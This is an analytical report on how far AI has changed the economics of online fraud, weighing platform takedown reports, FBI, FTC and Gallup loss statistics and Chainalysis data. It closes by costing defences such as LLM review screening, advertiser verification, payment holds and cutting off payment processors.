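Advertiser suspensions tripled in 2024 and then fell by more than a third, so they are too erratic to support any conclusion. PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report* reports Google's explanation that its Gemini models now target bad advertisers more precisely. Google also says that wrongful suspensions fell by 80%, so some of the advertisers suspended in 2024 may have been honest businesses.

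The platform reports support the claim that fake content has probably become cheaper relative to accounts, and nothing in the seller figures suggests that AI has made a verified account cheaper. The reports cannot show how much of the growth in reviews and ads is due to AI.

### What Meta's investigators found

Case studies can fill some of the gaps, because investigators look at how an operation worked as well as how much of it they deleted. Meta reports in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that scammers now use AI at every stage but have not automated the whole process. They still struggle to set up businesses that can plausibly receive money, to move the money without alarming the victim, and to launder it. Meta also says that platforms' long experience in spotting automated behaviour limits how many accounts a scammer can run. Meta has an interest in making that claim, but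 its point about the difficulty of handling money matches the cost estimates.

A large removal count can consist of accounts that cost little to create and had not yet lost anybody money. In one case, Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had hardly been used. It believes somebody was storing them so that they would look old and legitimate by the time a scammer needed them. Text-message verification for a Meta account costs 8 cents on average, so verifying all of them would have cost about $46,000.

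Meta spotted these accounts partly because software had generated their Hindi names using letter combinations that no native speaker would use. An LLM could have supplied believable names for almost nothing, but the operator apparently hadn't used one. If the next operator does, Meta will lose this clue, and its removals could fall while the number of fake accounts rises.

Meta also reports that complaints about ads impersonating the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, and Google reported a 90% drop for a similar kind of ad in 2024. User reports are a useful check on removals because they don't depend on the platform's own detectors, but people report only what they notice. Meta found scammers switching from impersonating global celebrities to impersonating local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identity is harder to check, so some of the drop may be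 due to less obvious fakes. It also broke up a network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts posing as charities and animal rescuers, and notes that many donors to such accounts never learn they were cheated.

### What would make the reports usable

Auditing random samples of published and blocked reviews would separate the terms of the formula. Suppose a site receives a million reviews, blocks 100,000 and publishes the rest. Auditors check 10,000 published reviews and find that 2% are fake, then check 1,000 blocked ones and find that 90% are. The site has therefore caught about 90,000 fakes and missed about 18,000. Prevalence is 10.8%, and the detection rate is 83%, plus or minus about two percentage points. Repeating the audit a year later would show which terms had changed.

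Because wording is a poor guide, the auditors would also need order records, payment data and links between accounts, which only the platform has. Testers can also measure detection directly by planting fakes and counting how many stay up, as the British consumer group Which? did on a small scale.

Meta already samples content to estimate the prevalence of nudity and violence, but the highlights of its latest enforcement report give no such figure for scams. Definitions also have to be stable for figures to be comparable over time. Instagram's prevalence of nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. A platform that has to change a definition could publish one year's figures under both the old and new definitions so that readers can link the two series.

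The reports also need to include how many people saw each item before it came down. An ad removed after ten views adds as much to the count as one removed after 10 million. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents, Meta's platforms show 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. This figure counts showings, so it cannot be compared directly with the 159 million ads removed in a year. Horwitz and Tham, who reported on the documents for Reuters, quote a Meta spokesman's reply that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

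Exposure figures can also test the cost estimates. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that analyses disinformation, reported 26,255 Facebook pages that Meta then took down in 2025. The group estimates that those pages had run 5.9 million ads with a combined reach of 2.34 billion, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). That is about 400 people per ad. At the $5 per thousand views assumed earlier, showing an ad once to 400 people costs $2, so making a new $10 video for every ad would cost five times as much as the advertising. Either most of the ads reused the same material or their makers spent almost nothing on it. Content can be the larger cost for these ads, as it can for ads that a fraudster tries out and drops. The estimate covers illegal gambling and pages posing as public authorities as well as fake endorsements.

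### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, already requires some of this. Platforms above a minimum size must publish, at least once a year, how much content they moderated, how far they relied on software, and how accurate that software was. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Google Maps and Amazon's store, must report twice a year and pay for an annual independent audit. Meta switched its worldwide reports to the same half-yearly schedule in 2026, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Platforms must also give priority to reports from organisations with "trusted flagger" status, which the Act created and Debunk.org holds.

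The Act does not require anyone to estimate how much fraud a platform missed. The accuracy figures cover the decisions that software made, and the auditors check the company's compliance with the Act rather than sampling its reviews or ads for fakes.

The European Commission also runs a public database in which online platforms, except the smallest, must record each decision to remove or restrict content. Its category for scams and fraud shows how many such decisions each platform reports and whether software made them. Because the database lists removals, it has the same ambiguity as the platforms' own totals. But each record gives the dates of both the content and the decision, so an analyst could work out how long a scam item typically stayed up before removal, which is close to the input required for N in the profit equation.

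The law also requires very large platforms to keep a public archive showing when each ad ran and how many people in the EU it reached, with each ad's entry kept for a year after its last showing. When a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, it deletes the ad's content and the advertiser's name from the archive but must keep the dates, the reach and the reason for removal. Researchers can therefore add up the EU reach of the scam ads that a platform eventually removed.

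## Checking the estimates against reported losses

Platform reports count the fraud that platforms caught, while loss statistics count the fraud that succeeded. They depend on the conversion rate p and the loss per payer L from the profit equation, and on two new terms:

reported losses = attempts × p × L × r

The new terms are the number of attempts and r, the share of the lost money that victims report. Cheaper content should mainly raise the number of attempts, but the reported total also rises if scammers find richer victims or if more victims report their losses.

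The cost estimates lead to different predictions for each fraud. AI cuts a template shop's costs by only about 5%, so it should have added little to losses from fake shops. Written conversations have become far cheaper for scammers who used to pay someone to hold them, so there should be more victims. There should also be more small losses, because a conversation that brings in $70 is now profitable. Fake reviews should hardly appear in the figures, because shoppers who buy a bad product because of them rarely learn there was a fraud to report.

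### Losses that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints about online crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints, which accounted for $893 million, or 4.3%, of the reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI had not included AI in its annual report before, so there is no earlier year to compare.

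Dividing the AI-tagged losses by all losses for each type of crime gives these shares.

| Type of crime | All losses | AI-tagged losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
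| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | $503 million | $3.7 million | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a manager to redirect a company's payment. Fake shops fall under non-payment and non-delivery, which also covers sellers who shipped goods and never got paid. The types in the FBI's breakdown account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-tagged complaints and $799 million of the $893 million in reported losses.

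Investment fraud causes the largest losses of any type on IC3's list and accounts for 71% of AI-tagged losses. The FBI describes two ways investment scammers use AI, and both match frauds estimated above. Chatbots let them hold thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and AI-made videos of celebrities and executives promote fake "investment clubs" on social media. Investment clubs account for about 1,600 complaints and $160 million, less than 2% of investment losses. Victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to distress scams, despite heavy press coverage of calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress.

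The average AI-tagged complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, almost twice the overall average of $20,700. Part of this gap arises because investment complaints, which involve large sums whatever the method, make up 19% of AI-tagged complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that AI helps scammers take more from each victim. Within tech support, romance and non-delivery, AI-tagged complaints had smaller average losses than the rest. For investment fraud they had larger ones, at $145,000 against $117,000.

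### Why the AI tag can be wrong in both directions

The FBI applies the tag when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down. Someone cheated by a fake shop usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the product descriptions. In Gressel and colleagues' seven-day trial, only one of the 22 volunteers realised, without being told, that a partner was an AI.

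The tag can also include scams that advertise AI without using it. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress, reports that deceptive claims about AI products have become more common, and that the agency has acted against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI could make customers. A victim of a fake trading platform supposedly run by an AI would probably mention AI in a complaint, even if people built the platform and wrote every message. This error is probably most common in investment fraud, the type with the highest AI share in the table.

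We can correct for both errors at once:

losses involving AI = tagged losses × share of tags that are right ÷ share of AI scams whose victims mention AI

If 70% of the tags are right and one in five victims of AI-enabled fraud mentions the AI, the true figure is $3.1 billion, or 15% of all reported losses. If only half of the tags are right but four in five victims mention the AI, it is $558 million, or 2.7%. If every tag is right and victims notice AI as rarely as the volunteers did, it is nearly $20 billion, or almost all reported losses. The tag therefore can't provide a useful upper limit on losses involving AI.

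The FBI concludes from the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but the gap would be the same if most investment scammers had not used AI. The figures are also inconsistent. One table gives 7,623 complaints and $659 million for cases tagged with both AI and cryptocurrency, and another gives 8,712 complaints and $742 million for what should be the same cases.

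Asking victims directly produces a higher figure. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), paid for by a coalition that includes Meta and JPMorganChase, surveyed 5,173 American adults. Of these, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. When Gallup asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, 12% said yes, more than five times the FBI's 2.2% of complaints. With a sample this small, the true share of victims who would say yes could be from about 9% to 15%.

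A direct question reminds people of details they would not volunteer, which probably explains much of the difference. It also invites guesses. Gallup let respondents decide whether AI was involved and warns that victims may find it hard to detect. Neither figure shows what AI contributed, since a scammer who used a chatbot only to correct grammar might have taken just as much money without it.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

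The annual totals show no faster growth in losses after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Growth should have sped up if AI had transformed the economics of most frauds.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $4.2 billion | $6.9 billion | $10.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Growth on the year before | – | 64% | 49% | 21% | 33% | 26% |
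| Losses reported to the FTC | About $3 billion | Over $6 billion | Nearly $9 billion | Over $10 billion | Over $12 billion | $15.9 billion |

Both series grew fastest in 2021 and 2022. AI may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed even more without it as the pandemic receded. The two series overlap because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database, so adding them would count some losses twice.

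The FBI's breakdown by type of crime allows a closer test.

| Type of crime | Losses 2023 | Losses 2024 | Losses 2025 | Complaints 2023 | Complaints 2024 | Complaints 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4,570 million | $6,571 million | $8,649 million | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
| Tech and customer support | $925 million | $1,465 million | $2,135 million | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 |
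| Confidence and romance | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | $310 million | $785 million | $503 million | 50,523 | 49,572 | 56,478 |

Non-delivery losses rose by more than 150% in 2024 and then fell by more than a third. The number of complaints hardly changed in 2024, so the average loss rose from $6,100 to $15,800, then fell to $8,900. A few very large commercial losses would probably cause such a swing, but AI's effect on the cost of building a shop would not. The number of complaints is a steadier measure, and it rose by 12% in two years, which fits the prediction that AI would change little.

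This is a weak test, though, because the category captures so few fake-shop losses that fake-shop orders could double without a noticeable change in the FBI's figures. The average loss of $8,900 is about 180 times the average order of $50 on the BogusBazaar network, whose orders came to roughly $17 million a year. Gallup found that victims who lose less than $125 report only about 3% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. At that rate, even if every BogusBazaar customer had been American, the network would have added only about $500,000 a year to a category that now totals $503 million.

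Tech-support losses have more than doubled since 2023, and the cost estimates do not explain why. These scams mostly rely on phone calls, for which AI voices were not clearly more profitable than cheap human callers, and only 0.9% of the losses are tagged as involving AI. Losses may have grown partly because scammers have found ways to take more from each victim, such as sending couriers to collect cash or gold, a job AI does not do. The FBI recorded about 725 complaints about couriers in tech-support and government-impersonation scams, with losses of $312 million, or around $430,000 per complaint.

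Cheap conversation should produce more victims with a smaller average loss, and investment fraud comes closest to this pattern. In 2025 complaints rose by 52% and losses by 32%, so the average loss fell from $137,000 to $118,500. But that is close to the 2023 average of $115,500, and 2024 may have been an unusual year. Romance and government-impersonation scams also depend on talking, and their average loss rose slightly in 2025.

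AI-generated text has its clearest cost advantage in phishing, yet phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million over the same period. Phishers may be sending better-targeted messages to fewer people, or victims and FBI analysts may now classify these cases differently. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

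Most of the FTC's figures suggest that thefts are getting larger. The FTC received reports from 2.6 million people in 2024, nearly the same number as in 2023, yet reported losses rose by about $2 billion. In 2025 the number of reports grew to 3 million. The FTC attributes the almost 430% rise in losses since 2020 largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

Advertising-based fraud may be growing faster than the rest. Nearly 30% of people who reported losing money in 2025 told the FTC that the scam started on social media. They lost $2.1 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure, while losses from all fraud rose to about five times their 2020 level. Shopping scams were the most commonly reported type on social media, and the FTC says they often begin with an ad offering an expensive item at a low price. This fits the estimate that cheap video helps fraudsters test more ads,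 but it also fits a shift of advertising and shopping to social media.

### Do scams that buy AI earn more?

Blockchain records provide a measure of losses that does not depend on victims' reports. Burns Koven, head of threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, told the US Senate in January 2026 that scammers had received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Burns Koven expected the figure to exceed $17 billion as investigators identified more of the scammers' addresses. Scammers had received over $12 billion in each of the past five years, so even the higher figure would be at most about 40% above the 2021 total. Losses reported to the FBI tripled over the same period. The comparison is rough, because the Chainalysis figures are worldwide and include only cryptocurrency, but it suggests that part of the growth in the FBI figure may come from a rise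 in reporting.

The same testimony contains the most direct comparison of scams with and without AI. Some sellers of AI tools, mostly Chinese-language vendors on Telegram who offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and LLMs, take payment in cryptocurrency, so Chainalysis can see which scam operations have paid them. Those operations took in $3.2 million on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for operations without a link to these vendors. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518, and they received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89.

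Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Daily revenue and the number of daily payments were both about nine times higher, so the average payment was nearly the same in the two groups. More persuasive scammers might be expected to get larger payments as well as more of them, but persuading more people to pay the same amount would also produce this result.

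Neither half follows if the operations that buy AI were already larger, and the testimony gives good reason to suspect that they were. In the same comparison for two other products, scams that use phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. If the products caused these differences, a phishing kit would be about 150 times as valuable to a scammer as AI. Every small-time scammer would also buy accounts in bulk, since text-message verification costs about 8 cents per Facebook or Instagram account and his income would rise more than two hundredfold. It is much more plausible that large, professional operations buy all of these products and beginners buy none.

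A 4.5-fold gap can appear even if AI tools have no effect. Suppose 100 large operations take $5 million each and 900 small ones take $300,000 each, and AI vendors sell to 45 large and 45 small operations.

| | Bought AI tools | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Large operations | 45 | 55 |
| Small operations | 45 | 855 |
| Average takings | $2.65 million | $584,000 |

The buyers take 4.5 times as much on average, because half of them are large operations, compared with 6% of the others.

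An opposite error would make any real advantage from AI look smaller. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchase, so some of the operations in the comparison group use AI too. The comparison is consistent with AI having a large effect, a small one or none.

Chainalysis could test the effect better with the data it already has. It could measure how much each operation's daily revenue changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare that with the change at similar operations that bought later or not at all. This would account for existing differences in size, but not for the possibility that operations buy AI when they are expanding anyway.

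### Who reports a loss

Gallup found that people reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and were far more likely to report those with larger losses.

| Loss | Share reported to the FTC or federal government |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

Differences in reporting rates distort any comparison between frauds. Suppose a fake-shop network takes $10 million from 200,000 people who lose $50 each, and an investment scam takes $10 million from 100 people who lose $100,000 each. At Gallup's rates, 6,000 of the shoppers report losses totalling $300,000, and 20 of the investors report losses totalling $2 million. The investment scam looks nearly seven times as large, though both took the same amount. Official statistics are therefore worst at detecting the small thefts that cheap AI conversation should have made profitable.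 For example, about three of every 100 people who lost $70 to a delivery-fee scam would appear in a federal database.

Dividing the FBI's AI-tagged losses by the 13% reporting rate gives $6.9 billion. This is probably too high, because most of the AI-tagged money comes from investment fraud, where losses are large and victims report more often. Using the 20% reporting rate for losses of $2,000 or more gives $4.5 billion. Neither calculation corrects errors in the AI tag itself.

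Victims are more likely to tell their bank. In Gallup's survey, they reported 55% of scams to a bank or other financial institution. Statistics based on banks' records, such as those of UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, should therefore miss fewer victims than the FBI's do, especially where banks have to refund customers, which gives victims a reason to come forward.

The reporting rate can also change from year to year. Of the victims who did not report, 58% said they were unsure where to do so, and a publicity campaign could raise the rate even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. The FBI also looks for victims itself. In 2025 its Operation Level Up notified 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not known. Many of those losses would otherwise have appeared in a later year's statistics or not at all.

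### How a few huge losses move the totals

Half of the victims in Gallup's survey lost between $125 and $2,000, and the median loss was $500. The mean was $5,578, about 11 times as high, because a few people lost tens of thousands of dollars. National totals depend on the mean, so those few large losses strongly affect them.

Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025. It multiplied 267 million adults by the 5.8% who said they had personally lost money to a scam and by their average loss of $4,371. Only about 300 respondents were personal victims. One more victim with a $500,000 loss would have raised the average by about $1,650 and the national estimate by about $25 billion. Gallup therefore gives a range of $33 billion to $114 billion. The survey could not detect a 20% increase in the true total and would have difficulty detecting a doubling.

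Other estimates are just as far apart. The FTC says fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported losses, which is about 16 times what they reported. F-Secure, which sells security software, estimates that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams in 12 months, according to TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient*. Gallup's figure for 2025 is 15 million. F-Secure also found that the number of people losing money had more than doubled in a year, while reports to the FTC rose by about 15%.

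An estimate of AI's effect has to be small enough to fit within these ranges. If AI had raised Americans' losses by 10%, the increase would be about $6 billion on Gallup's central figure, almost seven times the total losses in the FBI's AI-tagged complaints. Even that increase would be too small to distinguish from chance in any survey or complaint count described here.

Medians and counts are less sensitive to extreme cases than totals. If the FBI and the FTC published the number of victims in each band of losses every year, an analyst could see whether thefts of under $125 were becoming more common. This would work even with only 3% of them reported, as long as that percentage stayed the same. Repeating Gallup's survey with the same questions would help to check whether it had.

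## Costing the defence

Surveys of victims are too imprecise to show whether losses have risen by a tenth, but platforms and banks still have to decide how much to spend on stopping fraud. The figure they need is

cost per dollar of loss prevented = (checks + wrongly blocked customers + staff and appeals) ÷ loss prevented

The cost of checks is the cost of screening every item, genuine or not. False positives add the cost of wrongly blocking customers, such as an honest reviewer whose post disappears or a shopper who goes elsewhere after the bank declines a card. Staff and appeals costs cover investigators and the people who answer complaints. A defence is worth having if the result is below one dollar, but the company paying for it may count only its own losses and not the victims'.

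### A million reviews a day

If a site receives a million reviews a day, 10% of them fake, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the genuine ones, the filter blocks 9,000 genuine reviews a day, or more than three million a year. If it also catches 80% of the fakes, about one in ten of the reviews it removes is genuine.

Putting a dollar value on this requires several assumptions. An LLM can check a review for at most 0.1 cents, the cost of an entire conversation with DeepSeek's model in Squire's experiment. A person earning $6 an hour who spends a minute on each review costs 10 cents per review. Each wrongly blocked review costs the site $1 in goodwill, and each fake that stays up costs shoppers 50 cents. A third of the wrongly blocked reviewers appeal, as do one in 20 of the fraudsters, and each appeal takes five minutes of staff time.

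| Cost per day | LLM screening | People read every review | LLM, 3% error rate | LLM, only 1% of reviews fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wrongly blocked reviewers | $9,000 | $9,000 | $27,000 | $9,900 |
| Appeals | $3,500 | $3,500 | $6,500 | $1,850 |
| Total | $13,500 | $112,500 | $34,500 | $12,750 |
| Loss prevented | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
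| Cost per dollar of loss prevented | $0.34 | $2.81 | $0.86 | $3.19 |

Screening reviews with an LLM costs a hundredth as much as having people read them, which makes a defence that would otherwise lose money worthwhile. With an LLM, checks are only 7% of the total cost, so cheaper models could save the site at most that much. Most of the remaining cost comes from mistakes. The site could have people check the 5% of reviews that the LLM finds hardest to judge, at a cost of $5,000 a day. If this halved the number of mistakes, it would save $5,250 a day, only $250 more than it cost. Even that would require staff to see more than the wording of a review, because people judge wording badly.

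The last column shows the same filter on a site with a tenth as many fakes. It costs more than nine times as much per dollar of loss prevented, and more than half of the reviews it removes are genuine. A defence that deters fraudsters therefore looks worse every year, because nobody can count the reviews they never tried to post. Amazon has this problem with its seller checks, which it says have reduced the number of fraudulent applications.

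### What companies say they spend

Platforms rarely publish the figures the equation needs. Amazon's Brand Protection Report for 2023 gave a budget of more than $1.2 billion and a staff of over 15,000, but these covered counterfeits and other abuse as well as fraud, and Amazon did not estimate the losses these efforts prevented.

The most quoted figure for banks comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks and fraud-detection tools. Its 2026 survey puts the total cost of fraud to US financial firms at $5.47 for every dollar lost (Randall, 2026, *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*). An earlier edition counted the stolen money, fees and interest, investigators' wages, fines, legal fees and the cost of recovering money (Security Magazine, 2019, *Merchants Spend $3.13 for Every Dollar of Fraud*). If the definition has not changed, one dollar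 of the $5.47 is the loss, and much of the other $4.47 is the cost of dealing with the fraud afterwards rather than of defending against it.

The ratio of total fraud costs to losses can also rise when a defence works. A bank with $10 million in losses and $44.7 million in other fraud costs has a total cost of $5.47 per dollar lost. If a better filter halves the losses and the other costs stay the same, the bank saves $5 million, but its cost per dollar lost rises to $9.94.

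Randall writes that the bill "has never been higher", but LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Every Dollar Lost to Fraud Costs North America’s Financial Institutions $5* (2025) gave a cost of $5.75 per dollar lost for US financial services firms a year earlier. The 5% fall may not be meaningful, since the number of executives surveyed dropped from 507 to 319. The executives were also estimating a cost that many of their firms don't measure well, as only 45% of firms in the 2025 survey tracked fraud by both payment method and channel.

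About 56% of the financial firms surveyed in 2026 told LexisNexis that their fraud controls had driven more customers away. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Retail and Ecommerce Companies Face More Than $5 in Costs for Every* (2026) reported the same percentage among US retailers, for whom each dollar lost to fraud cost $5.13. Neither survey release gives the number of customers who left or what they would have spent, so the cost of wrongly blocking customers, the largest term in the review example, remains unknown for the whole industry.

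### Where a defence acts

Defenders can try to recognise AI content, make accounts more expensive, screen advertisers, delay payments or cut off the fraudster's payment processor. The table compares these defences using the AI-built shop described earlier, which made $201 in 15 days. The size of each intervention is invented, and the profits are calculated from the shop's own costs.

| Intervention | Profit of the AI-built shop |
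|---|---|
| None | $201 |
| Perfect detection of AI-built sites, so that the fraudster goes back to a template | $159 |
| Merchant account costs $2,000 instead of $500 | −$52 |
| Payment processor delays payouts until complaints arrive, so the share lost rises from 30% to 50% | −$99 |
| Adverts cost the shop 50% more | −$174 |
| Processor closes the account after seven days and keeps the takings | −$448 |

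Detecting AI content is the least effective defence here, because AI saved this fraudster little. It would work far better against scripted conversations. If a marketplace could reliably spot an LLM in its chats, scammers would have to go back to paying people, and the delivery-fee scam would need one payer in 48 chats to break even instead of one in 1,230. But honest sellers also use chatbots to answer enquiries, and detectors do worse on text from models absent from their training data, so the marketplace would wrongly block many of its own customers.

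Making accounts more expensive or slower to open works against every fraud that uses them up quickly. Honest customers also have to spend the extra money, or the time proving who they are, but only once, while a scammer who loses an account every 50 chats has to do it for each replacement.

#### Screening advertisers

The best evidence on screening advertisers comes from internal Meta documents that Horwitz and Tham obtained for Reuters. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate probably included much more than the vendor's fee.

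Taiwan forced Meta to verify all advertisers by threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell 96% and impersonation scam ads fell 94% over the following year, but it was also scanning ads with its own AI system and collecting reports from the public.

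Suppose one advertiser in 100 is a fraudster who would take $5,000 from victims. Verifying all 100 costs $2,000. If verification prevents 29% of the loss, it costs $1.38 per dollar of loss prevented. If it prevents 96%, it costs 42 cents. Checking only the riskiest advertisers would be cheaper. New advertisers seem the obvious place to start, since Meta calculated in 2022 that seven in ten of them were promoting scams, banned goods or products it considered poor. If one new advertiser in ten were a fraudster, verifying only new advertisers would cost 14 cents per dollar of loss prevented, even if it prevented only 29% of the loss.

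These figures overstate the benefit of verification because some of the fraud moves elsewhere. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries, and according to a Meta document from March 2025, the harm moved with them. Fraudsters can also rent an account that has already passed the checks. Using his own name, Horwitz posed as someone who wanted to advertise a get-rich-quick scheme and paid three agencies $30 or less each for access to accounts belonging to Meta's Chinese partners. His ads reached more than 20,000 people. A $30 fee would cut the AI-built shop's profit from $201 to $171, before the agency's commission on ad spending.

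Meta also charges suspected fraudsters more to win its ad auctions, a policy it calls "penalty bids". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. A surcharge of about 40% would make the AI-built shop lose money on every order. But an affiliate recruiting for the investment call centres could afford $3.50 a click, seven times what the shop pays. Penalty bids therefore drive out small frauds first, while those that take thousands of dollars from each victim can pay the surcharge.

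#### Delaying payments

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. In principle the delay gives the victim time to change their mind, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the theft.

| Per million payments, 100 of them scams | Scam takes $2,000 | Scam takes $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments held | 5,000 | 5,000 |
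| Scams among them | 50 | 50 |
| Victims who change their minds | 25 | 25 |
| Loss prevented | $50,000 | $1,750 |
| Cost at $5 per held payment | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost per dollar of loss prevented | $0.50 | $14.29 |

The $5 covers a phone call and the customer's annoyance, and 4,950 of the 5,000 held payments are genuine. Delaying payments can therefore save more than it costs against investment fraud, but not against the delivery-fee scam. This is a problem because small thefts are the ones that cheap AI conversation has made profitable.

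#### Cutting off payment processors

The classic evidence for this approach is from 2011, when researchers bought goods from shops advertised in spam and traced which bank handled each payment. The 76 purchases for which they received transaction details went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Web hosting was plentiful and a domain name could cost under $1 in bulk, but even a payment account rented through a middleman took at least five days to open, and the middleman withheld part of the takings as security.

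In test purchases up to mid-2012, a seller's payment account usually disappeared within 30 days of a brand owner's complaint to the card networks. The researchers' next order then went through a different bank in 69% of cases and failed in 21%. For accounts that disappeared without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. The failure rate was higher for sellers of pirated software, at 38%. Switching banks was expensive because the old bank could keep a security deposit of more than $1 million. Some sellers began asking new customers for photo ID to keep out undercover buyers, and their affiliates complained that real customers were cancelling orders.

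The method is cheap for the defender. In the 2011 study, the researchers paid no seller network more than $277 in total. Suppose a test purchase costs $50 and an hour of an investigator's time costs $30. If that $80 closes an account eight days early and six shops share it, it prevents 96 orders worth $4,800, at less than 2 cents per dollar of orders prevented. The saving shrinks if the shops have a spare account. But fraudulent shops still seem to depend on few accounts, since ten accounts served 55% of the domains that Bitaab and colleagues could link to an account.

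#### When fraud moves elsewhere

Success against one kind of fraud can push criminals towards another. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) shows that fraud involving device tokens, the stand-in card numbers that phones use to pay, fell by 9.6% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Over the same period, losses from enumeration, in which software guesses card details by trial and error, fell by 16%. Visa also identified nearly $1 billion in scam activity in the second half of 2025 and calls scams the fastest-growing category of consumer fraud, but gives no growth rate.

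British figures show a similar split. According to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, fell by 5% to £703.4 million in 2025, while authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is persuaded to send the money, rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Unauthorised fraud therefore fell by about £37 million and APP fraud rose by about £92 million, so criminals switching from one to the other could explain less than half of the increase, unless they took more after switching.

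### Meta's income from scam ads

A platform that sells advertising to fraudsters earns money from the fraud it is supposed to stop. In November 2025, Horwitz reported that Meta had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. A separate document put annual income from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion.

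Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. According to Stone, Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud, which went ahead. He said the documents gave a selective view.

The $7 billion can be used to check the advertising price assumed earlier. Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion of these higher-risk ads a day, so it earned about $1.28 per thousand, roughly a quarter of the $5 assumed for the endorsement video. If 1% of viewers click, a click costs about 13 cents instead of 50, and the AI-built shop would make about $760 in 15 days instead of $201. The average includes countries where advertising is cheap, so a fraudster targeting Americans would pay more. Still, the earlier estimates probably understate what fraudsters earn from ads.

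Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. The reasoning behind such a threshold resembles Herley's account of whom a scammer should pursue. If H is the harm a fraudster would do and W the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser, a ban is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds

W / (H + W)

A threshold of 95% makes sense only if W is 19 times H. That ratio is plausible for a company that counts its own lost revenue but little of what victims lose. If the company counted victims' losses in full and W equalled H, the threshold would be 50%. The documents do not show that Meta chose 95% this way, and penalty bids give it an option between banning an advertiser and doing nothing.

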